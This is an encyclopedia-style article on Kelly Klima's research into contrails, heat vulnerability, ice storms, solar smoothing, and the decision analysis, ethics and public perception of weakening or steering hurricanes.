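# Kelly Klima: hurricane risk, climate adaptation and technology policy at RAND

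## Education, posts and fields of research

Kelly Klima is an engineer and decision analyst at RAND, a nonprofit public policy research institution in the United States. Her publications cover aircraft contrails, hurricanes, heat waves, ice storms and solar power, and in 2020 she and six co-authors published a RAND report on the ethics of military AI. For her doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh, she studied whether deliberately weakening a hurricane could make sense, given the cost, the odds and the public reaction. She compared the cost of weakening the storm with the cost of changes to roofs and shutters, whereas disaster planning usually takes the storm as given.

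Klima studied mechanical engineering at the California Institute of Technology, graduating in 2003. She then earned two master's degrees at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), one in aeronautics and astronautics in 2005 and one in earth, atmospheric and planetary science in 2008. She received her doctorate in engineering and public policy from Carnegie Mellon in 2011, then worked in the same department as a research scientist. Her Carnegie Mellon University staff page, *Kelly Klima*, lists hazard mitigation, climate adaptation and energy decisions among her subjects.

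Klima moved to RAND at some point between 15 December 2015, when a conference programme still listed her at Carnegie Mellon, and 2020, when the military AI report came out. *Dr. Kelly Klima*, an undated biography from XPRIZE, an organisation that runs prize competitions, gives her title as senior engineer. She is also a professor of policy analysis at the Pardee RAND Graduate School and an adjunct assistant professor at Carnegie Mellon.

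At Carnegie Mellon, Klima taught a course on climate adaptation for critical infrastructure and founded SUCCEED, a summer programme on climate and energy for school students. The conference abstract *Summer Center for Climate, Energy, and Environmental Decision Making (SUCCEED)* describes the 2011 pilot, which comprised a two-day workshop for teachers and a free five-day school for students about to enter 10th grade. Carnegie Mellon was still running a shorter version in 2024. Klima also holds a floodplain manager's certificate from the Association of State Floodplain Managers, a practitioner's qualification that few academic climate researchers would need.

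### Contrails and ocean heat

Like much of Klima's later work, the first MIT thesis, *Assessment of a global contrail modeling method and operational strategies* (2005), examined a physical problem, what people could do about it and what that would cost. Contrails are lines of ice cloud that form behind aircraft when water vapour in the exhaust freezes. They soon vanish in dry air, but if the air is humid enough they persist, spread and can trap heat. The thesis combined a model of aircraft performance with global weather data to predict where persistent contrails would form, then tested whether airlines could fly around those places.

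Klima compared the model's predictions for 53,844 flights over the continental United States during one week in November 2001 with contrails that NASA researchers had identified in satellite images. The two did not match, and both had errors. Perhaps 40–50% of the satellite pixels marked as contrails were natural streaks of cirrus cloud, since the marked streaks mostly ran north to south, while most aircraft routes run east to west. Between 60 and 90% of the marked pixels were also in places where the weather data showed too little humidity for ice cloud to last, so the humidity data were wrong for the day. The simulated contrails were several degrees long, while the observed ones were about one degree long.

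Klima still used the model, for estimates she called preliminary. She rerouted 581 continental flights and 628 flights over the North Atlantic above, below or around the humid regions. Assuming perfect knowledge of the weather and no air traffic control, rerouting each aircraft individually removed 65–80% of persistent contrails and cut operating costs by 5–7%.

That saving mostly reflects the choice of baseline. Airlines do not fly the cheapest possible routes, so any optimised route costs less than the real ones. Measured against routes that minimised fuel, which is the fairer comparison, avoiding 55–85% of the contrails took 2.5–3.5% more fuel and raised operating costs by roughly 1–2%. Burning more fuel also emits more carbon dioxide. The results assume perfect weather data, which is a large assumption because the thesis had just shown the humidity data to be unreliable. Klima also warned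 against extending the results to other regions or seasons.

In the same period she contributed to a related, larger-scale project called SAGE, a system for estimating aviation emissions worldwide. Carnegie Mellon University's list of her publications includes three 2005 reports on SAGE for the US Federal Aviation Administration and a 2007 journal article about it, by a team under Brian Kim.

Klima's second thesis, *Effects of Variable Wind Stress on Ocean Heat Content* (2008), turned from the atmosphere to the ocean. Wind drag on the ocean surface, known as wind stress, mixes warm surface water with colder water below. Climate modellers had paid little attention to the effects of short bursts of wind, as opposed to the average wind. Klima first examined wind data from 1978 to 2007 and found that the variation within a month was about as large as the monthly average. She then ran an MIT climate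 model with and without the fluctuating wind under three conditions: no outside influence on the climate, the weak influence observed over the previous century, and strong greenhouse warming.

The fluctuations changed the state of the ocean in the first two cases, but under strong warming the heating overwhelmed their effect. More surprisingly, wind that varied over a month or less could set off slow changes in the ocean. In this model, surface wind was the main source of year-to-year variation in the overturning circulation, which carries warm water toward the poles and returns cold water at depth. Klima's finding came from a coarse model, with ocean cells two degrees or more across, and it would be rash to treat it as a measurement of the real ocean.

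The physics of storms was the part useful to Klima's later career. A hurricane draws energy from warm surface water and leaves a cooler wake because its winds stir up the water below. If cold water reaches the surface before the storm arrives, the storm has less energy to draw on. Klima's doctorate examined this possibility. Her doctoral committee included Kerry Emanuel, a hurricane scientist whom she had thanked for advice on her 2008 thesis.

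### Adaptation research after the doctorate

Besides hurricanes, Klima worked on everyday adaptation in three studies from 2015. This means preparing people and infrastructure for the weather and energy supply they are likely to have.

Klima and her colleagues studied which Pittsburgh neighbourhoods a heat wave would hurt most and where the city should put extra cooling centres, public places where people can get out of the heat. *A Heat Vulnerability Index and Adaptation Solutions for Pittsburgh, Pennsylvania* (Bradford, Abrahams and colleagues, 2015) appeared in a journal with Klima as last author. She was first author on the conference presentation that December (Klima, Abrahams and colleagues, 2015).

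A vulnerability index combines many facts about a neighbourhood into one score. Facts such as poverty, age and poor housing may occur together, so simply adding them up would count the same disadvantage several times. The team used factor analysis, a statistical method that groups variables that rise and fall together into a few underlying factors and builds the score from those. Researchers disagree about which data and calculations to use, so the team computed a range of indices from census data and looked for the best sites under each one.

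Klima and colleagues found the same three areas with every method they tried: Downtown, Shadyside and Highland Park in the northeast, and Squirrel Hill in the southeast. They concluded that factor analyses of heat vulnerability are more robust than people had thought. This helps city officials, because their choice of sites does not depend on which method a statistician prefers. Health records would still be needed to show whether people in those neighbourhoods fall ill more often in a heat wave. Klima later returned to the subject at RAND as second author of *Identifying Resilient, Sustainable Cooling Strategies for Los Angeles* (Park, Klima and colleagues, 2025), which covers how landlords might keep rented houses below a maximum temperature.

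Ice storms posed a different problem because it was not clear whether climate change would make them more or less common. Freezing rain forms when snow melts as it falls through a warm layer of air, then passes through a shallow cold layer near the ground and freezes on whatever it touches. If the whole column of air warms a little, a place that was too cold to have the melting layer may gain one, while a place that was just cold enough at the surface may now get plain rain. In an early version of the work, *Historic and Future Ice Storms*, Klima and Morgan (2014) put the damage from a single storm in New England and upstate New York in December 2008 at between $2.5 billion and $3.7 billion.

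M. Granger Morgan had been Klima's doctoral adviser. The two took historical soundings, the temperature profiles that weather balloons record as they rise, and altered the temperatures to match a plausible future climate. They counted how often the altered profiles would produce ice storms. The 2014 version of this analysis covered four weather stations prone to such storms.

In *Ice storm frequencies in a warmer climate*, Klima and Morgan (2015) reported that warming would shift ice storms toward the poles and toward midwinter. Southern locations would have fewer ice storms all year, while northern ones would have fewer in spring and autumn but more in winter. After roughly accounting for surface conditions, they expected more frequent storms through much of the winter in eastern Canada, and in the United States west of the Appalachians as far south as Tennessee.

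Klima and Morgan called this a thought experiment, an apt label because warming an old temperature profile keeps the old weather patterns in place. If the patterns also change, the frequencies could be higher or lower, and Klima and Morgan acknowledge that changes in variability might strengthen or weaken the result.

The third study is about energy. A solar plant's output fluctuates as clouds pass over. Many advocates of solar power hope that connecting plants in different places will partly cancel these fluctuations, because clouds will not reach all the plants at once. Klima and Apt (2015), in *Geographic smoothing of solar PV*, tested this with 13 months of actual output from large plants in the Indian state of Gujarat. To their knowledge, nobody had published such an analysis using detailed generation data from plants of that size.

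They mainly used the power spectrum, which shows how strong a signal's fluctuations are at each frequency, from slow to fast. For solar plants, the strength falls at high frequency *f* roughly as *f* raised to a negative power, and a steeper fall means weaker rapid fluctuations. The exponent was between −1.23 and −1.56 for most single plants and −1.66 for twenty plants connected together. When the frequency rises tenfold, the spectrum falls by a factor of about 17 with an exponent of −1.23 and about 46 with −1.66.

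Connecting the twenty plants reduced fluctuations by 23% on a six-hour scale and by 45% on a one-hour scale. Half of the benefit came from the first four or five plants, and by 12 to 14 plants each extra one added only about 1%. The largest single plant in the data, at 322 megawatts, had an exponent of −1.76, steeper than that of all twenty together. Klima and Apt inferred that spreading plants across Gujarat could achieve no more smoothing than building one very large plant. A grid operator there would still need other ways to cover fast swings in supply. The result is for one region with one kind of climate, and spreading plants out might smooth output more where cloud patterns are different.

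### Decision analysis and expected value

None of these three studies settles what anyone should do. They supply the ingredients: how likely the ice storm is, how much smoothing a connection buys. Decision analysis is the method for putting such ingredients together. The analyst lists the available actions, then the possible outcomes of each, and gives every outcome a probability and a cost or value. The usual summary is the expected value, the average of the outcomes with each one weighted by its probability. When the outcomes are losses, the quantity to compare is the expected cost:

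expected cost = price of the action + sum of (probability × damage) over all outcomes

In an invented example, a coastal town faces a 1-in-10 chance this year of a severe storm that would do $50 million of damage. The town could hire flood barriers for $2 million, which would limit the damage to $20 million. Or it could spend $0.5 million on an untested device with an even chance of working. The device would limit the damage to $10 million if it worked, but would not reduce it if it failed.

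| Action | Price ($ million) | Average damage if the storm comes ($ million) | Expected cost ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 50 | 0.1 × 50 = 5.0 |
| Flood barriers | 2.0 | 20 | 2.0 + 0.1 × 20 = 4.0 |
| Untested device | 0.5 | 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 50 = 30 | 0.5 + 0.1 × 30 = 3.5 |

The untested device has the lower expected cost if it has an even chance of working, but that chance is a guess. If the chance is below 37.5%, the barriers become the better buy. So the town only needs to know whether the chance is above or below 37.5%.

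The method can also be used to calculate how much a trial of the device is worth. Suppose a trial could establish beforehand whether the device works. The town would buy the device after a good result (expected cost $1.5 million) and the barriers after a bad one ($4 million), for an average of $2.75 million. That is $0.75 million less than the expected cost of buying the device without a trial, so the trial is worth at most that much. Research on an intervention can therefore be worth funding well before there is a good case for deploying it.

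The average doesn't show the worst case. The town could suffer $50 million of damage with the device, but at most $20 million with the barriers. A town that could not recover from a $50 million loss might sensibly pay extra to rule it out. The average also doesn't show who bears the loss, or whether residents would blame the council for a failed device when they would never blame it for the weather.

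Klima's doctoral thesis, *Does Tropical Cyclone Modification Make Sense?* (2011), applied this kind of reasoning to South Florida. It replaced the barriers with stronger buildings and the device with floating pumps that would cool the sea in a hurricane's path.

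## Weakening hurricanes compared with strengthening buildings

Others had applied decision analysis to hurricanes before Klima. In 1962 the US government set up Project Stormfury, in which aircraft dropped silver iodide into the clouds around a hurricane's eyewall, the ring of cloud where the winds are strongest. In theory the silver iodide would help droplets form and release heat, the eyewall would move outward and the winds would slow. But hurricanes also replace their eyewalls and change strength naturally, and the researchers could not tell those changes from the effects of seeding. The government ended the project in 1983. *Benefit-cost assessment of potential hurricane modification*, from Carnegie Mellon's climate decision centre, CEDM, called the project's results "decidedly unimpressive".

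While Stormfury was still running, Howard, Matheson and North published *The Decision to Seed Hurricanes* (1972). They estimated average property damage of up to about $250 million in 1969 dollars, under different assumptions about how likely seeding was to reduce peak winds. They concluded that seeding was a complex decision with uncertain consequences, partly because a government that alters a storm takes on a responsibility that nobody has for a natural one.

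The US Department of Homeland Security revived the idea with a workshop in 2008 and funded a review of possible methods, Project HURRMIT, in 2009. Klima judged that many of the proposed methods would not work and chose the one she thought was closest to being ready for use, the wind-wave pump. Her thesis shares much of its analysis with two journal papers. In the first, *Does It Make Sense To Modify Tropical Cyclones?* (2011), Klima, Morgan and colleagues asked whether the pumps, if they worked as advertised, would reduce losses more cheaply than shutters and stronger roofs.

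### Cooling the sea with pumps

A hurricane gets its energy from the temperature contrast between the warm sea and the cold air at the top of the storm. A small patch of cool water weakens the storm more than an equally cool broad region does, because the air over a broad region is cooler too, so the contrast shrinks less.

Each pump is a tube hanging from a buoy, with a valve at the bottom. The valve opens as the buoy drops into the trough of a wave and closes as the next wave lifts it, which pushes cold water up the tube. Klima assumed tubes 3 metres wide and 300 metres long, reaching water about 10°C colder than the surface.

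A 3-metre wave every 10 seconds lifts about 2.1 cubic metres of water a second through a tube of that width, or about 183,000 cubic metres a day. With the pumps 333 metres apart, each cools a block of water 333 metres square and 30 metres deep, about 3.3 million cubic metres. A day's cold water is 5.5% of that volume, enough to cool the block by about 0.55°C. Klima used a cooling of 0.5°C a day, levelling off at 1–1.5°C.

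She considered two ways of using the pumps. The first was to cover a roughly 220 by 200 kilometre area of sea off Miami for the whole hurricane season. This would take about 350,000 pumps, cost $0.9–1.5 billion a year and cool the surface by 1–1.5°C. The second was to put just over 200,000 pumps in the path of one approaching storm, which would cost $400–700 million and cool the surface by 0.5–1°C. At $2,000–3,500 per pump plus 25% for maintenance, the seasonal figure amounts to buying new pumps every year, so longer-lasting pumps would reduce the annual cost. However, the price per pump came from Philip Kithil of Atmocean, a company that developed such pumps.

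Emanuel ran 500 simulated hurricanes through the box with and without the cooling, and Klima fitted an equation to the results. A Category 3 hurricane, with winds of 111–130 miles per hour, lost about 7% of its wind speed after an hour and a half over water cooled by 1°C, and about 15% after two hours. After seven hours or more it could collapse. The case for the pumps depends on this fast response. A storm that weakens so fast could also recover fast over warm water, so the pumps would have to be close to the coast.

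Klima listed several practical problems and left them unsolved. The Gulf Stream would carry free-floating pumps north, and within about a day it would rewarm a patch cooled for a single storm. The pumps would obstruct ships, possibly including rescue vessels, and the colder water might harm coral reefs. Part of the box lies in Bahamian waters.

### Twenty-seven versions of Hurricane Andrew

Klima and her co-authors supposed that a storm like Hurricane Andrew, which struck Florida in 1992, was 48 hours from the Miami area. They used records of Atlantic storms from 1953 to 2004 to estimate how its wind speed, forward speed and bearing might change over 12 hours. Each of the three could fall, stay about the same or rise, which gives 27 possible storms, each with its own probability.

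In the middle scenario, the storm's bearing changes by no more than 5° (probability 0.24), its wind speed by no more than 5% (0.42), and its forward speed by no more than 5% (0.22). Multiplying these probabilities gives a combined probability of 2.22%. The most likely storms turn clockwise, and in 21% of cases the storm curves out to sea and never reaches land.

The team then estimated the losses with HAZUS, the US Federal Emergency Management Agency's software for natural hazards. HAZUS maps the winds along each storm's track, estimates the damage to each type of building at those wind speeds, and adds up the losses using census data on the buildings in each area. The team modeled the pumps by lowering the wind speeds, and hardening by reducing the damage that buildings suffer at a given wind speed.

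As a check, Klima used HAZUS to estimate the losses from Hurricane Wilma (2005) and got $18.9 billion in 2002 dollars. The recorded loss was higher, though she gives it as $20.6 billion in one place and $29.1 billion in another, both in 2005 dollars. She attributed the gap to flooding and indirect losses, which the wind model omits. HAZUS estimated the average damage in each census tract well but could not predict which houses would be damaged.

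The first analysis also left out storm surge, because the sea floor off Miami and the height of the land limit it in most of the 27 storms. But in one unlikely scenario, surge caused $60.6 billion of damage and wind caused $76.6 billion.

### Losses, costs and the chance of failure

The thesis has a table of losses for all 27 storms. The second column below gives the middle scenario. The third gives the expected loss in Florida and Georgia, calculated from the whole table.

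| Measure | Loss in the middle scenario ($ billion) | Expected loss over 27 storms ($ billion) | Cost of the measure ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.0 | 50.0 | 0 |
| Pumps, 0.5°C cooling | 18.3 | 37.0 | 0.4–0.7 per storm |
| Pumps, 1°C cooling | 7.7 | 22.8 | 0.9–1.5 a year |
| Pumps, 1.5°C cooling | 3.3 | 13.4 | 0.9–1.5 a year |
| Shutters on all homes | 22.0 | 35.0 | 2.1–2.7 a year |
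| Shutters on all homes and businesses | 15.0 | 25.8 | 2.1–2.7 a year |
| All hardening | 8.1 | 13.8 | depends on roof work |

In the middle scenario, 1°C of cooling prevents $26.3 billion of the $34.0 billion loss, while shutters on every home prevent $12.0 billion. The pumps also cost less per year. The shutter figure is based on the cheapest aluminium panels that meet South Florida's building code, with the cost spread over 30 years.

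According to both the thesis and the first paper, home shutters reduced damage slightly more than 1°C of cooling did in the most probable storm. This doesn't match the table. For the most probable storm that reaches land, the table shows losses falling from $53.5 billion to $20.9 billion with cooling from the pumps, but only to $37.3 billion with home shutters.

The cost of shutters on businesses also looks doubtful. Klima and colleagues put it at only $4–5 million a year for all of Florida, less than the $15–17 million for Georgia, while shutters on Florida's homes would cost $1.4–1.8 billion. They estimate that shutters on businesses in both states would reduce the expected loss by another $9 billion for about $20 million a year, but the shutters would be a worse buy if the true cost is much higher.

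All of this assumes that the pumps are in the water and working when the storm arrives. Klima and colleagues worried that after several false alarms, officials might hesitate to pay for another deployment and so have no pumps in place for a storm that did hit. Shutters and stronger roofs stay in place for 30 years or more with little maintenance. The team therefore calculated the probability of pump failure above which hardening buildings became the better choice.

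The result can be roughly reproduced from the table. Seasonal pumps cool the sea by 1–1.5°C, so take the average of those two expected losses, $18.1 billion, and the midpoint of each cost range. If *p* is the chance that the pumps fail, the expected costs in billions of dollars are:

pumps = 1.2 + (1 − *p*) × 18.1 + *p* × 50.0

shutters on homes and businesses = 2.4 + 25.8 = 28.2

Shutters on homes and businesses have the same expected cost as the pumps when *p* is about 28%. Klima and colleagues reported 30% as the threshold above which the shutters have the lower expected cost. Above 60%, shutters on homes alone also have a lower expected cost than the pumps.

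Full hardening is a stronger alternative to the pumps, but they did not give a threshold for it. It reduces the expected loss to $13.8 billion, lower than with seasonal pumps, so its ranking depends on the price of roof work. Klima estimated the cost in Florida at $1–1.5 billion a year for reinforcing the joints between roofs and walls, and $6.5–10 billion for strapping every roof to the foundation. At the lower price, full hardening and perfectly reliable pumps each total about $19 billion, so even a small chance of pump failure would make hardening the better option.

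Ning Lin, who worked on the second paper, later noted in *An Integrated Approach to Assess and Manage Hurricane Risk* (2016) that ranking the options by expected cost also assumes a risk-neutral decision maker. The range of possible costs was narrower for hardening than for pumps, so a cautious government might prefer hardening even if its average cost were slightly higher.

In a June 2010 talk, Klima suggested hardening buildings against moderate storms and modifying large ones. The later table only partly supports this. Five of the 27 storms would do more than $100 billion of damage if nobody acted, and full hardening did better than 1°C of cooling in four of them. With 1.5°C of cooling, the pumps did better in three of the five. A government could use both, since the pumps slow the wind and hardening helps buildings withstand what remains.

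A larger limitation of the first study is that it assumes a storm is already approaching. Seasonal pumps cost money every year, even though most years bring no such storm. If they save about $32 billion when an Andrew-like storm approaches and cost $0.9–1.5 billion a year, they break even only if such a storm approaches at least once every 21 to 35 years, ignoring any savings from lesser storms.

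### Five stretches of the Miami coast

The second paper, *Hurricane Modification and Adaptation in Miami-Dade County, Florida* (Klima, Lin and colleagues, 2011), addressed this problem by looking at storms of every size over many years and adding storm surge. It covers five small coastal areas, each with between $160 million and $2.2 billion of buildings. The paper appeared online in December 2011 and in the journal's 2012 volume.

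The team worked with return periods. A surge with a 100-year return period has a 1% chance of happening in any year, and a house that stands for 30 years has about a 26% chance of facing at least one. Historical records contain too few hurricanes to estimate how likely such rare events are at one spot, so the team simulated 500 storms in today's climate and 500 for each of three levels of cooling. It then estimated the wind and surge in each area and entered the results into HAZUS.

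In four of the five areas, surge did more damage than wind for return periods up to just over 500 years. In the other, Region 1, wind damage overtook surge damage at about 30 years. In the thesis, a 50-year event causes $227 million of wind damage and $125 million of surge damage in Region 1, compared with $272 million of wind damage and $696 million of surge damage in neighbouring Region 2. Wind does more damage than surge in rare, extreme events because surge damage rises in proportion to water height, while wind damage rises with roughly the cube of wind speed.

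A dike was the best protection against surge in four areas. In Region 5, six kilometres of dike would cost $0.2–4.7 million a year, while raising every home by one foot would cost at least $13.5 million. Region 1 was again the exception, and for return periods beyond 200 years the best choice there was to raise all buildings by a foot and use the pumps every season. A dike that stopped at the edge of an area would make flooding worse at its ends, so a real one would need to be longer and more expensive.

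The best choice against wind in every area was to combine seasonal pumps with every available form of hardening, again assuming that the pumps work. If only one could be chosen, pumps were better for periods shorter than about 5 to 20 years, depending on the area, and hardening was better for longer ones. The pumps look affordable here because Klima and colleagues charged each area only its share of the regional cost, a few million dollars a year, but no neighbourhood could buy that protection alone.

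The HAZUS software cannot combine wind and surge damage, and adding the two could count the same damage twice. The software also produced an odd result in some blocks, where losses fell as the water rose from 2.0 to 2.1 metres. Klima traced this to the way HAZUS draws its flood zones, estimated the error in residential damage at 3–4% for a 2-metre surge, and smoothed the figures.

The second paper found slightly higher winds and surges with 1.5°C of cooling than with 1°C, which weakens the first paper's finding that the extra half degree greatly reduced losses. The team attributed this to very cool water making the lowest layer of air stable, which confines friction to a thin layer near the surface and lets the winds above keep spinning. If the extra half degree brings no benefit, the pumps' expected loss in the calculation above rises from $18.1 billion to $22.8 billion, and shutters on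 homes and businesses do better than the pumps once the pumps' chance of failure exceeds about 15%, instead of 30%.

### Later evidence on ocean cooling

In 2022 David Nolan, an atmospheric scientist at the University of Miami, and colleagues tested Klima's assumption that artificially cooling the ocean could weaken hurricanes. The University of Miami's *Artificial ocean cooling to weaken hurricanes is futile, study finds* (2022) quotes Nolan as saying that the result might seem obvious, but people file new patents for such schemes every few years.

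*Would artificially cooling the ocean ahead of a land-destined tropical cyclone* used a detailed weather model in which powerful storms crossed cooled patches of ocean of different sizes on the way to the coast. The largest patch covered 260,000 square kilometres, an area bigger than Oregon, and weakened the storm by only 15%. The paper also used a theory of how strong a storm can become over a given ocean, which predicted that cooling could weaken storms enormously, especially fast-moving ones over a deep layer of warm water. But the theory assumes that the cooled ocean is infinitely wide, whereas a real storm crosses a limited patch and soon reaches land.

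That patch is about six times the size of Klima's box. The 15% refers to the storm's central pressure and total wind energy, so it isn't directly comparable with her figures for wind speed. But if the storm stays the same size, a 15% cut in energy slows its winds by only about 8%. Klima's equation predicted nearly as large a reduction after an hour and a half over a far smaller patch. The newer simulations are better evidence on this point because they follow the storm's response in detail all the way to land.

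The disagreement is mostly about whether the pumps would work, which Klima never claimed to have shown. Both the thesis and the first paper called an operational programme premature. The first paper also made "a strong case for extensive hardening of structures", and Nolan's team similarly advised spending the money on stronger infrastructure, evacuation and forecasting. But Klima and her co-authors also thought the pumps deserved field trials, which the 2022 results make much harder to justify.

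If damage rises with the cube of wind speed, winds 8% slower would cut damage by roughly a fifth, or about $11 billion for the average Andrew-like storm. Filling the largest patch with pumps would cost $5–9 billion a year at Klima's prices. Even if the pumps could match the simulated cooling, they would pay for themselves only if such a storm approached Florida every year or two.

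## Steering storms, public anger and legal responsibility

Klima's pumps would have slowed a hurricane's winds by cooling the water. In the simulations that Klima and colleagues used in 2011, cooler water did not change a storm's direction or forward speed, so the storm would still have hit the same towns, only less hard. Steering raises a harder problem because it changes who gets hit. If a government turns a storm away from Miami and it comes ashore in Georgia, people there lose homes that the storm would otherwise have missed.

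In 1947 a pilot working for Project Cirrus, a US government programme, dropped dry ice into a hurricane. The next day the storm changed direction and hit the Georgia coast. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Unintended consequences*, it is still unclear whether the dry ice contributed to the change, but the public blamed the government and the project ended. In the Forum for Climate Engineering Assessment's *Could climate engineering technologies weaken hurricanes?* (2017), Doug MacMartin, a climate engineering researcher at Cornell University, said the moral complications of steering hurricanes were so worrying that it was better not even to explore the technical side.

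### The case against steering, even for free

In her thesis, Klima recommended further research on steering storms because preliminary work by Kevin Sharp suggested that it might reduce damage. She asked how certain a technique would have to be before anyone could justify using it, and what would follow if a government moved a storm from a rich, crowded community to a poor, sparsely populated one, or accidentally sent it over a city.

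A year later, Klima and Morgan (2012) answered the question about certainty in *Thoughts on whether government should steer a tropical cyclone if it could*. They acknowledged that nobody had a plausible way to steer a hurricane, but supposed that someone found one. They imagined a storm heading for Florida's east coast, took damage figures from their earlier modelling, and assumed that the intervention cost nothing. They worked through three simplified scenarios in which steering changed where the storm made landfall. They concluded that even under these assumptions, the complexities of the decision would probably always make steering undesirable unless the government could be almost certain of sending the storm to the open ocean.

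Assuming a free method is generous to steering. If a free method isn't worth using, an expensive one isn't either.

But expected value alone doesn't lead to such a strict rule. Let *L* be the expected loss if the government leaves the storm alone, *M* the expected loss if steering fails, and *p* the chance that steering sends the storm safely out to sea. A free method lowers the expected loss when:

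(1 − *p*) × *M* < *L*, which means *p* > 1 − *L*/*M*

The Andrew-like storm in Klima's earlier work had an expected loss of about $50 billion. If failed steering pushed the storm onto a richer stretch of coast and doubled the loss, the method would have to work more than half the time. If failure left the loss at $50 billion, any chance of success would be enough to justify trying. By this reasoning, a 95% threshold makes sense only if a failure costs 20 times as much as doing nothing.

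The demand for near certainty must therefore rest largely on things that total property damage doesn't measure, such as who loses and who is to blame. People who care only about total harm will find the demand too strict, since refusing a method that works 80% of the time also leaves people to suffer, while those who think a government must not endanger people who were safe will find it about right. The second view is more pressing in Florida, because about one in five of the Andrew-like storms would curve out to sea anyway, and a failed attempt could bring one of these ashore.

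However, three scenarios on one coast are weak evidence for "always". The answer could differ in a place where a storm that turned the wrong way would usually hurt nobody.

### Diverting Hurricane Sandy in a simulation

In *Weather Jiu-Jitsu*, Huang, Liu and Lall (2026) proposed steering a storm by disturbing the winds that carry it, rather than the storm itself. Because the atmosphere is chaotic, a small disturbance in the right place can grow into a large one. They used Aurora, an AI weather forecasting model, to test this on Hurricane Sandy, which struck New Jersey and New York in 2012. In the simulation, cloud seeding a week before landfall moved the storm's track by about 322 kilometres.

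The technical study behind the experiment is Huang's *Steering Tropical Cyclones Using Small Perturbations in an AI Weather Model* (2026). To choose where to seed, Huang calculated the finite-time Lyapunov exponent, which measures how fast neighbouring parcels of air drift apart. At three sites around the Caribbean it was between 1.47 and 1.62 per day, so a small gap between two parcels would grow 19- to 26-fold in two days.

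Huang then heated and dried the humid air within 300 kilometres of each site, as if seeding had frozen 60% of its water vapour. After five days, the storm was only about 36 kilometres off its original course. By then it had reached a region where a trough of low pressure could pull it west into New Jersey. The original storm turned west, while the altered one went southeast, and by the seventh day they were 361 kilometres apart. Seeding at random sites moved the storm by only 98 kilometres on average, so the choice of site mattered a lot.

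The amount of seeding also mattered. Freezing 30% of the vapour reduced the shift to 121 kilometres, and freezing 10%, which Huang considers nearly realistic, reduced it to 9 kilometres. The full-strength version warmed the lowest layer of air by 21°C. Huang therefore describes the work as a theoretical sensitivity analysis, not an operational strategy. The essay's statement that control takes less than 2% of a system's energy comes from much simpler equations, not from the Sandy runs. Aurora's training data also covered a period that included Sandy, and the model does not enforce physical laws such as the conservation of energy.

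Even if someone solved the seeding problem, the Sandy experiment would still fail Klima and Morgan's test, because the diverted storm passes dangerously close to Cape Cod, Nantucket and Martha's Vineyard. Emanuel, Klima's former co-author, pointed this out in Gizmodo's *Wild New Study Claims We Can Nudge Hurricanes Away From Land*, adding that if the storm destroyed Nantucket, "you're going to be in for some lawsuits". Emanuel also described a trade-off between energy and predictability, because a weaker nudge needs more days to grow, which makes it harder to predict where the storm will end up.

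A shift of 36 kilometres is much smaller than the track errors of 100–200 kilometres that, Huang notes, often decide whether a storm hits land or stays offshore. An operator would have to produce that shift several days ahead and correctly predict whether the storm would hit land. The sensitivity that lets a small nudge change a storm's track also makes the track hard to predict with near certainty.

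Lall accepts that an intervention could make the weather worse elsewhere. In ASU News' *'Weather jiujitsu' could help us combat extreme weather* (2026), he said the next step was to demonstrate continuous control, in which operators watch each nudge's effect and use the next to correct it. The team would then test it on a storm that was going to stay over the ocean. Continuous correction might bring steering closer to the certainty that Klima and Morgan wanted, but nobody has yet shown that it works.

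After Hurricane Lala hit Hawaii in August 2026, an article in The Free Press nevertheless suggested steering such storms into the empty Pacific. Hawaii is a better candidate for steering than Florida because it has open ocean on all sides.

### What Florida residents thought

Psychologists have found that people tend to judge a harmful action more harshly than equally harmful inaction, which is called omission bias. Klima therefore expected people to be angry if a hurricane damaged their area after scientists had tried to change the storm. She asked Florida residents how they would react, and *Public perceptions of hurricane modification* (Klima, Bruine de Bruin and colleagues, 2012) reports the results. The team used the mental models method, which starts with open-ended interviews to learn what people believe and how they talk about it, then uses the answers to write a survey.

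Klima interviewed ten Miami residents by telephone. All ten had been through a hurricane, but none brought up changing a storm as a way to reduce damage. Five had never heard of the idea, and one of the others suggested "putting giant fans on the coastline". When Klima described attempts that had gone wrong, the interviewees assumed scientists had meant to send the storm where it went. Nobody considered that the storm might have changed naturally, although all ten had said earlier that nature can't be predicted. Eight would accept being hit by a storm that had been heading for another area if it had become much weaker.

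The survey covered 157 Florida residents who answered advertisements aimed at the Miami area. They rated 15 ways of reducing damage from 0 (not effective at all) to 6 (extremely effective), and "a government attempt to change a hurricane" came last:

| Strategy | Category 5 storm | Category 1 storm |
|---|---|---|
| Having buildings up to code | 5.59 | 5.36 |
| Hurricane shutters | 5.27 | 5.16 |
| Better dikes | 4.48 | 4.19 |
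| Using a spray to kill mould | 3.09 | 3.10 |
| Government attempt to change the hurricane | 2.70 | 2.18 |

The mould spray was a decoy that no agency recommends for hurricane damage. Klima writes that the spray and hurricane modification differed significantly for Category 5 storms, but her table marks no statistically significant difference. People were less dismissive of future technology. Their average response to the statement "we will never develop the technology to change a hurricane" was 2.76, close to the midpoint of the scale.

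Klima next asked respondents what would happen to a hurricane that was forecast to make landfall in 12 hours. For a Category 5 storm, 4.3% expected it to miss its forecast landfall if left alone, compared with 16.4% if scientists tried to change it. The share expecting it to weaken rose from 25.9% to 40.5%. For a Category 1 storm, that share fell from 6.4% to 0.9%.

Klima and her co-authors concluded that people expected modification to change a storm's path but not necessarily to reduce its strength. In her thesis she went further, writing that people expected it to focus more on path than on intensity. The interviews support this better than the survey, in which more people expected a modified Category 5 storm to weaken than to land somewhere new.

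The survey's main test concerned anger. Respondents imagined that scientists had tried to change a hurricane, which then hit their area, and said how angry they would be at the scientists, from 0 (not at all) to 6 (extremely):

| Damage compared with the forecast | Forecast to hit their area | Forecast to go elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| More | 2.89 | 3.48 |
| Same | 1.75 | 3.06 |
| Less | 1.03 | 1.88 |

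People were angrier when the damage was worse than forecast, and angrier when the storm had been heading somewhere else. A storm that arrived unexpectedly but did less damage than forecast made them about as angry as one that matched the forecast. Average anger across all the scenarios was below the midpoint of the scale, so most of it was mild. The storms were imaginary, and people who had lost their homes might feel differently. Scientists had tried to change the storm in every scenario, so the answers don't show whether people would be less angry after a natural one.

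In a separate question, people felt better about modification once Klima specified that it would only reduce wind speed. Average fear fell from 2.70 to 1.62 and happiness rose from 2.87 to 3.79. Klima guessed that they had been picturing a change in the storm's path, but she did not test this. She suggested that governments would meet less resistance if they tried to weaken storms without moving them.

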